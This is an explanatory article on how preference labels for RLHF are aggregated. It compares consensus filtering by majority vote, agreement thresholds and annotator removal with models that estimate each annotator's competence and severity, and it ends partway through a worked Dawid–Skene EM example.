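# Modeling Annotator Competence and Severity Instead of Filtering Preference Data by Consensus

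## Preference labels and why annotators disagree

Preference data record people's judgments of a language model's output. Developers use them in the later stages of training to push a model that only continues text toward answers that people find helpful and not harmful. Annotators, also called raters, supply the judgments and often disagree about the same text.

A developer with conflicting labels has two broad options. Consensus filtering keeps only the majority label for each item, only the items with enough agreement, or only the annotators who usually agree with the rest. The alternative keeps every label and fits a probabilistic model that estimates each annotator's accuracy and strictness, so a label's weight depends on who gave it. The two approaches differ largely in how they treat an annotator who is right when all the others are wrong, and in how they handle mistakes that all the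 annotators share.

### From a choice to a reward model

The most common type of preference record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" Answer A explains that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B is a cheerful yes with no caveats. The annotator picks A.

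*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers usually use such choices to change a model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

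The reward model makes a limited set of human labels useful beyond the cases annotators judged. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it has to generalize from the comparisons in the dataset to prompts and answers nobody has judged, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. Errors in the labels can carry over to these new cases and users too.

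Label formats vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Annotators for HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 12,000 pairs, instead gave each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. For harm labels, an annotator reads a single text and decides whether it is, say, hateful, offensive or normal.

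The number of annotators per item also varies. HelpSteer2 has three to five. MultiPref, another public dataset, has two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers for each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly draws one of those four labels per pair to imitate typical RLHF data collection. With only one label per pair, no annotator can be outvoted and disagreement can't be observed.

Human preference labels are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the inputs to Gemini's post-training.

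### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the ibuprofen warning has a score of 2 and the cheerful yes a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the warning is σ(1), about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

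In training, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and uses the formula to find scores that make those choices probable. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 for a label of A and about 1.31 for a label of B. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, and the model had only this pair to fit, the total penalty would be lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1.

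The formula has a score for each answer but no term for the annotator. It therefore assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality and have the same odds of preferring A. Halpern and colleagues describe annotators under this view as "interchangeable", with their disagreements treated as noise around a common truth. But a 73 to 27 split can arise in different ways. Every annotator might be unsure and pick A about three times in four, or 73 might always pick A while 27 always pick B. If each annotator judges the pair only once, the counts and the fitted scores are the same in both cases.

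Collecting more pairwise choices may not help separate annotators' differing preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden mix of preferences among differing annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. A model of individual annotators needs additional information, such as a record of who gave each label across many items that several annotators labeled.

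### Four sources of disagreement

Disagreement among annotators is too common for developers to ignore. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which no annotator had a strong preference. Such disagreements can have at least four causes.

**Carelessness or ignorance.** An annotator at the end of a long shift clicks on the left-hand answer without finishing it. Another reads both ibuprofen answers closely, does not know that the drugs interact, and picks the cheerful yes because it sounds confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Both annotators made a mistake, but trying harder would have prevented only the first one.

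Annotators can disagree because they set different thresholds for the same label. Two annotators may agree that the cheerful yes is wrong for some patients, and on how wrong it is, but disagree about whether to call it harmful. One applies the label to anything that might hurt somebody, while the other reserves it for answers likely to cause serious injury.

Annotators can disagree because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a user writes that their father has died and that they need to cancel his phone contract. One answer lists the steps, while the other opens with condolences and offers to help draft a letter. If annotators are asked which is more "helpful", one may take the word to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also use "helpful" as an example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and argue that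 such annotators are measuring different things under one name.

Annotators can disagree because they hold different values, even when neither has made a mistake. For example, a user might ask for a joke about the founder of a religion, and the two responses are a mild joke and a polite refusal. Two annotators read both carefully and understand the question in the same way. One prefers the refusal because they believe nobody should mock what others hold sacred, while the other prefers the joke because they believe no religion should be exempt.

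*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes a finer division, with five sources of disagreement: error, ambiguous instructions, items that lack the information needed to settle the label, subjectivity, and annotators of the wrong kind for the task, such as an AI system labeling data meant to capture human preferences. It separates these sources because each calls for a different remedy, and the same reasoning applies to the four above. Retraining an annotator may correct a mistake, but it does not clarify a vague instruction, and where values differ it amounts to telling someone what to believe.

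A label alone rarely shows why the annotator chose it. Repeating the question helps a little. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 comparisons again after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for choices they had first marked "much better" and only 59% for "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals answering inconsistently. This inconsistency is not always due to carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that annotators also give answers when they have no real preference, because the task requires one. A stable label rules out pure guessing but little else, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or who is consistently misinformed, will also give stable labels.

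Observing annotators at work has not settled why they disagree either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded their reading with a mouse-tracking interface and found no link in its data between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more.

There is better evidence that annotators apply different thresholds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts that some annotators called hate speech and others merely offensive. The posts come from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts with three annotators each, who also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58% marked word sets with more than half their words in common, and some marked exactly the same words. Average overlap was no lower than among pairs who chose the same label. This would be unlikely if annotators had skimmed or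 misread the posts. The overlap fits a difference in thresholds well, but it would look much the same if annotators understood "hate speech" differently or held different values about it. Muhumuza and colleagues also concede that with only three annotators, a two-to-one split might be one person's mistake.

### Competence, severity and systematic error

An annotator model represents some of these differences as numbers. *Competence* is how likely an annotator is to give the correct label or, in comparisons, how closely the annotator's choices follow true differences in quality. A single number can be too coarse, because an annotator may recognize almost all harmless answers but miss most harmful ones.

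*Severity* is an annotator's constant tendency to rate the same items lower than others do, or to demand more before applying a label. It is separate from competence. An annotator who gives 2, 3 and 4 to answers that everybody else scores 3, 4 and 5 has ordered them perfectly, but a check for exact agreement would count all three scores as wrong. Differences between annotators can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of scores at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

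A constant shift of this kind cancels when the same person scores both answers in a pair and only the difference counts, but not when different people score the two answers or when the task is a yes-or-no harm label.

*Systematic error* is error that leans one way and does not average out as more labels come in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple account of why it persists. Let p be the probability that annotators would prefer answer A under normal conditions. Suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators working under some influence, such as prolonged distress, that raises this probability by δ. The dataset as a whole then shows a preference of

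p + fδ

With p = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the result is 0.53. A hundred independent labels would estimate that figure with a random error of about 5 percentage points, and ten thousand with about half a point. Collecting more labels reduces the random error but not the 3-point shift. In Bradley–Terry terms, the shift adds about 0.12 to the score difference.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge this seemingly negligible effect. Training normally includes a penalty, of strength λ, for drifting away from the starting model. In the idealized case, an extra score difference d multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(d/λ), so at λ = 0.1 a difference of 0.12 more than triples them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer distress among annotators as a hypothesis but have not measured it in preference data. The same arithmetic applies to any influence that pushes labels in one direction.

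Shared ignorance works the same way, and under a majority vote it gets worse as annotators are added. If each annotator independently has a 40% chance of noticing that the cheerful yes is dangerous, the majority will notice it 35% of the time with three annotators, 27% with nine, and 15% with twenty-five.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Work on annotation uses "minority" for three things that have little to do with one another.

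An *outvoted correct label*, or minority-but-correct judgment, is a correct label that fewer than half of an item's annotators gave. For example, two out of five annotators correctly flag the ibuprofen answer as dangerous. Both terms describe the vote on a single item, and the same two annotators may well be in the majority on the next one.

A *minority class* is a kind of item that is rare in the dataset. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* when they report minority recall, the share of items of the rarest class that a method labels correctly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each answer is labeled by three annotators who recognize a harmless answer 90% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, majority voting will label about 96% of all the answers correctly but find only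 about 7 of the 20 harmful ones, a minority recall of 35%. Of the 13 it misses, about 9 had one annotator who recognized the harm but was outvoted. No annotator recognized the harm in the other 4 or so, so there is no correct label to recover. About 26 harmless answers also had one correct annotator who was outvoted. Most of the outvoted correct labels in this example therefore belong to the common class, and a method could raise minority recall while recovering few of those outvoted labels.

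A *social minority* is a group of people, and its influence on majority-vote labels depends on how many of its members are in the annotator pool. If 4% of annotators belong to a group and three annotators drawn at random judge each item, members of the group will form a majority on fewer than one item in 200. Muhumuza and colleagues cite an argument by Fleisig and colleagues that the majority vote may be systematically wrong about statements aimed at a group that is small in the pool. This is plausible when members recognize an insult that others miss, but members also disagree among themselves, and their labels are not necessarily correct. HateXplain contains no demographic information about its annotators, so the "minority values" in the title of Muhumuza and colleagues' paper are those of the outvoted annotators, who may or may not belong to a social minority.

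### What a correct label requires

An annotator can be outvoted but correct only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote. Whether one does depends partly on the role the developer gives annotators, and Coyne separates three. In the first, annotators extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine, so the correct label is the one the developer would have given. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way. In the second, annotators supply evidence. A lone annotator can be right about a fact, such as whether two drugs interact, even if everyone else disagrees. But if the evidence concerns what a community thinks, the developer is estimating a proportion, and no single label is right or wrong. In the third, annotators have authority to decide as representatives of the public, so there is no separate correct answer that could make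 the result of their vote mistaken.

When an item has a correct answer, two tests can compare consensus filtering with annotator modeling. The first counts how many outvoted correct labels each method preserves, either as the item's final label or as a judgment that still carries weight in training. It should also count the correct majorities each method overturns, because a method that always overruled the majority would otherwise score well. The second test measures how much systematic error remains in the dataset and in a reward model trained on it. Doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other. For example, a method might preserve dozens of outvoted labels on medical questions by learning which annotators know some pharmacology, but leave in place a preference for confident prose that those annotators share with everyone else.

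## How consensus filtering works and what it removes

Consensus filtering has three variants. One discards the labels that lost a vote, another discards whole items with split votes, and the third discards everything from annotators who often disagree with the majority. Many projects combine them.

Voting is the usual way to settle conflicting labels. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Most projects that resolved disagreements did so by majority vote, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic method. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) still describes assigning one fixed label per item as more common than keeping the spread of labels.

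### Keeping the majority label

The developer collects several labels for an item and keeps the most common one. If two of five annotators flag the cheerful yes to the ibuprofen question as dangerous and the other three call it safe, the dataset records the answer as safe, just as if all five had agreed. This variant keeps every item but discards the record of which ones annotators disagreed on. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that each item has a single true label and that disagreement only obscures it.

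Majority voting on comparisons also changes what a reward model learns. If 100 labels for a pair split 73 to 27 in favor of response A, the Bradley–Terry model fits them best with a score difference of about 1. If the developer replaces those labels with a single label for A, a larger difference always fits that pair better.

Majority votes can also tie when the number of annotators is even. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts on each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an "expert majority" would depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset.

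### Why voting works

The usual justification is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose M annotators, an odd number, each choose between two labels and each has probability p of being right. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) p^k (1 − p)^(M − k), summed over every k above M/2

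where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of M. If p is above 0.5 and the annotators err independently, this chance approaches certainty as M grows.

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time.

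Both conditions matter. When p is below 0.5, as in the earlier example of shared ignorance about the cheerful yes, adding annotators makes the majority worse. Independence means that, once the item is fixed, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for what happens when it fails. With K judges who each err with probability ε, and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

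ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

By this measure, K correlated votes are equivalent to K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, nine annotators are equivalent to three independent ones, and adding more annotators can never raise that number above four. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for panels of AI judges.

Shared mistakes can leave a panel barely more accurate than its best judge, or even less accurate. *SLMJury* formed all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best models, and the best jury reached 89.61% accuracy against 89.55% for the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its best individual model outperformed the whole panel. These results concern AI judges. Human annotators may share fewer mistakes, but people who learned the task from the same guidelines are unlikely to be fully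 independent.

The size of a majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right once the votes are in:

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

Here q is 1 − p and d is the majority's lead in votes. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split 8 to 6. Only the lead matters, so an 8–6 vote is as trustworthy as a 2–0 vote. For three annotators at 80% accuracy, a 3–0 vote is right 98.5% of the time, while a 2–1 vote is right 80% of the time, the same as for one annotator. This is a good reason to distrust split votes.

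### Requiring agreement on each item

In the second variant, the developer discards an item if too small a share of its annotators chose the most popular label. In *HATS* (2026), where people chose the better of two automatic transcripts of speech, 819 of 1,000 items met a 70% threshold and only 371 were unanimous.

The effect of an agreement threshold depends on the number of annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. With five annotators, it would also keep pairs with a 4–1 vote.

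If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so they agree on 52%. About 1.5% of the labels that survive the filter are therefore wrong, compared with 10.4% under a simple majority vote. Per thousand items, the filter discards 480, of which 384 had a correct majority and 96 had one correct annotator whom the other two outvoted.

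If some items mislead people, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, all three are right on 6.4% of these items and wrong on 21.6%. Requiring unanimity keeps 28% of the items, and 77% of the labels it keeps are wrong. A simple majority vote would have been wrong on 65%, so requiring unanimity raises the error rate on these items.

The figures below show the combined effect in a hypothetical dataset of 900 ordinary items and 100 misleading ones, with three annotators per item.

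| Items | Number | Wrong by majority vote | Kept by unanimity | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary (80% accuracy) | 900 | 94 | 468 | 7 |
| Misleading (40% accuracy) | 100 | 65 | 28 | 22 |
| All, after rounding | 1,000 | 158 | 496 | 29 |

Filtering lowers the error rate from about 16% to 6%, but the misleading items' share of the remaining errors rises from 41% to 75%. The filter removes random errors, which make annotators disagree, and can concentrate shared errors, which make them agree. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether annotators agree because they are right or because they share an error, since three annotators agree on 28% of items whether each is right 60% of the time or 40%.

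### Current practice

Recent dataset papers filter by consensus with varying strictness. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students labeled each pair against a written criterion. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. This left 3,725 pairs, which are used only for testing.

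In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA filtered both labels and pairs. They collected three to five labels for most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. They then averaged the three labels, rounded the result and dropped pairs that came out at zero, such as those labeled −1, −1 and 1. The first check removed 10% of the pairs and the second removed 22% of the rest, which left 7,118 pairs for training, about 70% of the original set.

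This rule can hide strong disagreement. If five annotators give −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, the three closest labels are 2, 2 and 3. The rule deletes the two −3 labels as outliers, and the pair is then treated as having near-perfect agreement.

The larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, uses the same rule. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators for it and released 40,476 samples. They exclude pairs with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or because annotators may have "missed important aspects of consideration". But if some annotators missed something important, others may have noticed it, and discarding the pair also discards their correct labels. A single annotator can also remove a pair by marking both answers as invalid, though they cannot overturn a majority's choice between the two.

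Image datasets can require even more agreement. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had 9 to 19 people judge each image pair and kept only the pairs with a confidence level above 95% for training. If that level is the share of annotators who agree, even an 18–1 vote would fail, at 94.7%. The training data also includes choices that individual users of the image generator Midjourney made, with no second opinion.

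### Which items disappear

Consensus thresholds remove hard and borderline items more often than easy ones. Three independent annotators all agree on 86% of items that each gets right 95% of the time, but on only 28% of items that each gets right 60% of the time. The filtered dataset therefore contains a higher proportion of easy items than the original.

Consensus filtering can remove a large share of preference data. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which collected comparisons of spoken translations, kept 2–1 votes as well as unanimous ones. Of its 1,162 comparisons with three raters, 547 split 2–1, so requiring unanimity would have removed 47% of them. *Whose Gold?* reports that in MultiPref, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 2,885 of 10,461 pairs (27.6%), and even on some of those pairs the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers.

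Scores on a filtered test set describe performance only on clear cases. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) tested automatic measures of transcript quality only on items where all annotators agreed. These made up 48.1% of the total, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. One simple measure, based on character errors, matched the human choice on 86% of the unanimous items, but its performance on the rest is unknown. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tested models only on pairs that participants had marked "much better", because their "slightly better" choices were very unstable.

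Not every filter removes mainly difficult items. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of AI agent transcripts and gave each pair an intended label by instructing the agent to perform worse in one transcript. Two AI judges then checked the pairs in turn, and a pair was rejected if either judge disagreed with its intended label. From a sample of 150 pairs that people also judged, the filter kept 104, and the share of labels matching the human majority rose from 73.3% to 84.6%. The human annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were apparently not much easier.

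But the filter also discarded many correctly labeled pairs. The percentages imply that, judged against the human majority, 24 of the 46 rejected pairs had wrong labels and 22 had correct ones. The second judge was especially wasteful, since 8 of the 10 pairs it rejected had correct labels.

### Removing annotators who disagree

The third variant requires a record of who gave each label. The developer calculates how often each annotator agrees with the majority, deletes all the labels from anyone below a chosen minimum, and recounts the votes.

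Suppose two pharmacists and three laypeople judge 100 medical answers. All five judge 70 of them correctly. The other 30 contain dangerous drug interactions, which the pharmacists flag and the laypeople miss. The laypeople agree with the majority on every answer, and the pharmacists agree with it on 70%. If the developer requires at least 75% agreement with the majority, it removes both pharmacists and all 200 of their labels, including the 60 that correctly flagged dangerous interactions but were outvoted.

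Removing the pharmacists from the pool changes the votes on the 30 dangerous answers from 3–2 to 3–0. A unanimity filter would have discarded those answers before the removal, but now it keeps all 30 with the wrong label.

Recruiting annotators who agree with past majority labels can strengthen the majority further. Suppose the developer replaces the pharmacists with people who match at least 16 of 20 old majority labels, and six of those 20 items involve drug interactions. A new pharmacist would match 14 and fail, while a layperson with the same blind spot as the first three would match all 20. In the next round, the panel would vote 5–0 for similar wrong answers.

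Ma and colleagues used the same pass mark, 16 out of 20, but took their reference labels from 20 professional artists instead of the annotators' own majority. This protects against the loop to the extent that the artists' judgment is sound. The test is also noisy, because an annotator who truly matches the reference 80% of the time would fail about 37% of the time.

A reward model can also carry one round's consensus into the next. *HPSv3++* (2026) discarded a human label when a general vision-language model and the earlier HPSv3 model both disagreed with it. HPSv3 had been trained largely on pairs with high agreement. This check, along with removing duplicates and faulty prompts, cut the dataset from about 309,000 pairs to 212,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the stronger step of reversing labels that conflict with two reward models.

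Developers can also remove annotators without comparing them to their colleagues, for instance by checking whether they contradict themselves. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video project with five professional annotators, hid check pairs among 5% of the items and discarded all data from anyone who failed. An expert who disagrees with the other annotators can still pass such a check if the expected answers are right. The annotators had earlier rated batches of 200 pairs and discussed their conflicts until agreement stabilized. Discussion may resolve differing thresholds and misunderstandings, but it may also make errors less independent, since an annotator whom colleagues talk out of a correct view then votes for the wrong answer.

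Agreement scores do not show which of these things has happened. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.489 to 0.878 through filtering alone. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high scores require developers to eliminate divergent annotators or labels, which confuses manufactured consensus with quality. Elimination is not always necessary, since clearer instructions and better-qualified annotators can also raise agreement. But a score calculated after filtering is poor evidence that the labels are correct.

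### The case for filtering

Filtering's main advantage is simplicity. Anyone with the votes can recompute the result and see why an item was kept or removed. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting partly because it needs no training data and has no settings to tune. It also cites earlier studies in which voting beat more complex probabilistic models when 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators labeled each item. With that many good votes, a model of the annotators may have little left to correct.

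Voting and item thresholds also work without annotators' identities. This matters because, as *Whose Gold?* points out, few public preference datasets keep each annotator's labels.

For some purposes, losing the contested items is acceptable. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations and grading criteria for testing language models. Its Consensus subset contains the 3,671 examples with at least one desirable behavior on which physicians agreed, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). *RubricsTree* (2026) used this subset for reinforcement learning because agreed criteria, such as referring emergencies to a doctor, give a steady and reliable reward. Coyne also considers a binary label defensible for objective facts, based on Condorcet's reasoning, but not for community standards.

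Filtering takes little computation but can require many labels per surviving item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of human annotation at $2 to $5 per comparison. If unanimity keeps 52% of the comparisons, each surviving one costs roughly $4 to $10. A developer could instead hire five annotators per item and accept votes of 4–1 or better. At 80% accuracy, this keeps 74% of items, with 0.9% of their labels wrong, and uses 6.7 labels per surviving item, compared with 5.8 under unanimity. On misleading items, where each annotator is right 40% of the time, the same change lets more errors through. The filter keeps 42% of these items, compared with 28% under unanimity, and 79% of their labels are wrong.

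## Estimating each annotator's competence from overlapping labels

A developer who knows each annotator's accuracy can use simple arithmetic to give accurate annotators more weight. When the accuracies are unknown, a statistical model can often estimate them from the labels themselves, as long as several annotators judged each item.

### The weight of a vote

Suppose that an answer is either dangerous or safe, that both are equally likely before anyone looks, and that annotators err independently. An annotator with accuracy p labels a dangerous answer "dangerous" with probability p, and a safe answer "dangerous" with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, a "dangerous" label from this annotator multiplies the odds that the answer is dangerous by p/(1 − p), and a "safe" label divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote has the weight

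w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the label with the larger total weight is more probable. An annotator who is right 50% of the time has a weight of 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. Below 50% it is negative, because a label that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite label.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) cites a 1982 proof by Nitzan and Paroush that no other decision rule makes fewer errors under these conditions. When all annotators are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a simple majority vote.

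Suppose two annotators with 60% accuracy label the cheerful "yes" to the ibuprofen question as safe, and one with 95% accuracy labels it as dangerous. The 95% annotator's label contributes odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for "dangerous", and the other two labels contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for "safe". The odds that the answer is dangerous are therefore 19 to 2.25, a probability of 0.89. A majority vote would record the answer as safe, and a unanimity filter would drop it. At least eight annotators with 60% accuracy would have to agree on "safe" to outweigh the one with 95%.

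If these three people label 1,000 items, the two weaker annotators will jointly oppose the stronger one on about 170, and the stronger one will be right on 152 of those. Majority voting gets 82% of the items right. The weighted vote gets 95% right, the same as the stronger annotator alone, because the other two can never outweigh that person.

The example assumes that dangerous and safe answers are equally common. If only 2% of answers are dangerous, the odds of danger start at 1 to 49, and the same three votes raise the probability of danger to 15%. The lone warning is then probably a false alarm, although the answer is still worth reviewing again.

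*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the weighting rule for two outcomes. With three or more labels, a single accuracy score per annotator may not be enough, because the evidence also depends on which wrong labels each annotator tends to choose.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Developers can measure annotators' accuracy with gold questions, which are items with known answers, but somebody has to establish those answers first. Without known answers, the problem looks circular. As Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) observe in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, developers could work out the correct labels if they knew which annotators to trust, but they need those labels to be sure.

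Patterns of agreement offer a way out. Suppose there are two labels and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. Then c₁₂ = a₁a₂. Three annotators provide three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the third annotator is

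a₃ = √(c₁₃ c₂₃ / c₁₂)

In the example above, the two weaker annotators agree with each other on 52% of items, and each agrees with the stronger one on 59%. So c₁₂ is 0.04, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.18, which gives a₃ = 0.9, or an accuracy of 95%. We can identify the best annotator from the agreement rates even though the other two often outvote that person.

For this calculation, the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance, because the same agreement rates would arise if the three annotators were right 40%, 40% and 5% of the time. The developer also has to assume that the annotators' errors are independent, because two people who share mistakes agree often and can look more accurate than they are.

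### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model for this task comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of individual observers who contributed to patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Their model has three parts:

- Each item i has a hidden true label, t.
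- Each label has a class frequency, π_t, the share of items for which t is the true label.
- Each annotator j has a confusion table. Its entry e_j(t, k) is the probability that the annotator chooses label k when the true label is t, so each row adds up to 1.

If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, and annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, the probability of all the labels on item i is

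P(labels of i) = Σ_t π_t Π_j e_j(t, y_ij)

The product runs over only the annotators who labeled the item, so no annotator has to label every item. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and tables that make all the observed labels most probable. This is hard to do directly because the true labels are unknown, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two easier calculations.

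The E-step takes the current frequencies and tables as correct and calculates the probability of each possible true label for each item:

q_i(t) = π_t Π_j e_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s π_s Π_j e_j(s, y_ij)

The M-step takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the frequencies and tables by counting, with each item counted in proportion to its probability:

e_j(t, k) = [sum of q_i(t) over items that j labeled k] / [sum of q_i(t) over all items that j labeled]

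π_t = average of q_i(t) over all items

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". No round makes the observed labels less probable, but EM can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so the result depends on the starting point. Developers often start from the majority vote. Toloka, a data-labeling company, includes the algorithm in its Crowd-Kit software library.

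*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to preference pairs with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. A confusion table can then show habits that a single accuracy figure would hide. For example, an annotator who avoids committing has high probabilities in the "tie" column even when one answer is truly better.

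### One round of EM by hand

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 30 answers as harmful or safe. The table groups the answers by how the three voted, and its last column gives the result of the round worked through below.

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Answers | Majority label | Probability of harm after one round |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 1 | harmful | 0.997 |
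| harmful | safe | harmful | 4 | harmful | 0.96 |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 4 | harmful | 0.96 |
| harmful | harmful | safe | 1 | harmful | 0.65 |
| safe | safe | harmful | 1 | safe | 0.64 |
| harmful | safe | safe | 2 | safe | 0.12 |
| safe | harmful | safe | 2 | safe | 0.12 |
| safe | safe | safe | 15 | safe | 0.01 |

The round starts by treating the majority labels as correct, which makes 10 answers harmful and 20 safe. The M-step therefore sets the frequency of harmful answers to 1/3. Ana labeled 6 of the 10 harmful answers and 18 of the 20 safe ones correctly, so her table has 0.6 and 0.4 in the "harmful" row and 0.1 and 0.9 in the "safe" row. Ben's table is the same. Chloe labeled 9 of the 10 harmful answers and 19 of the 20 safe ones correctly.

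The E-step then recalculates every answer. For the one that only Chloe called harmful, the two products are

harmful: 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.048

safe: 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027

The probability of harm is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.027) = 0.64, so the model overturns the majority.

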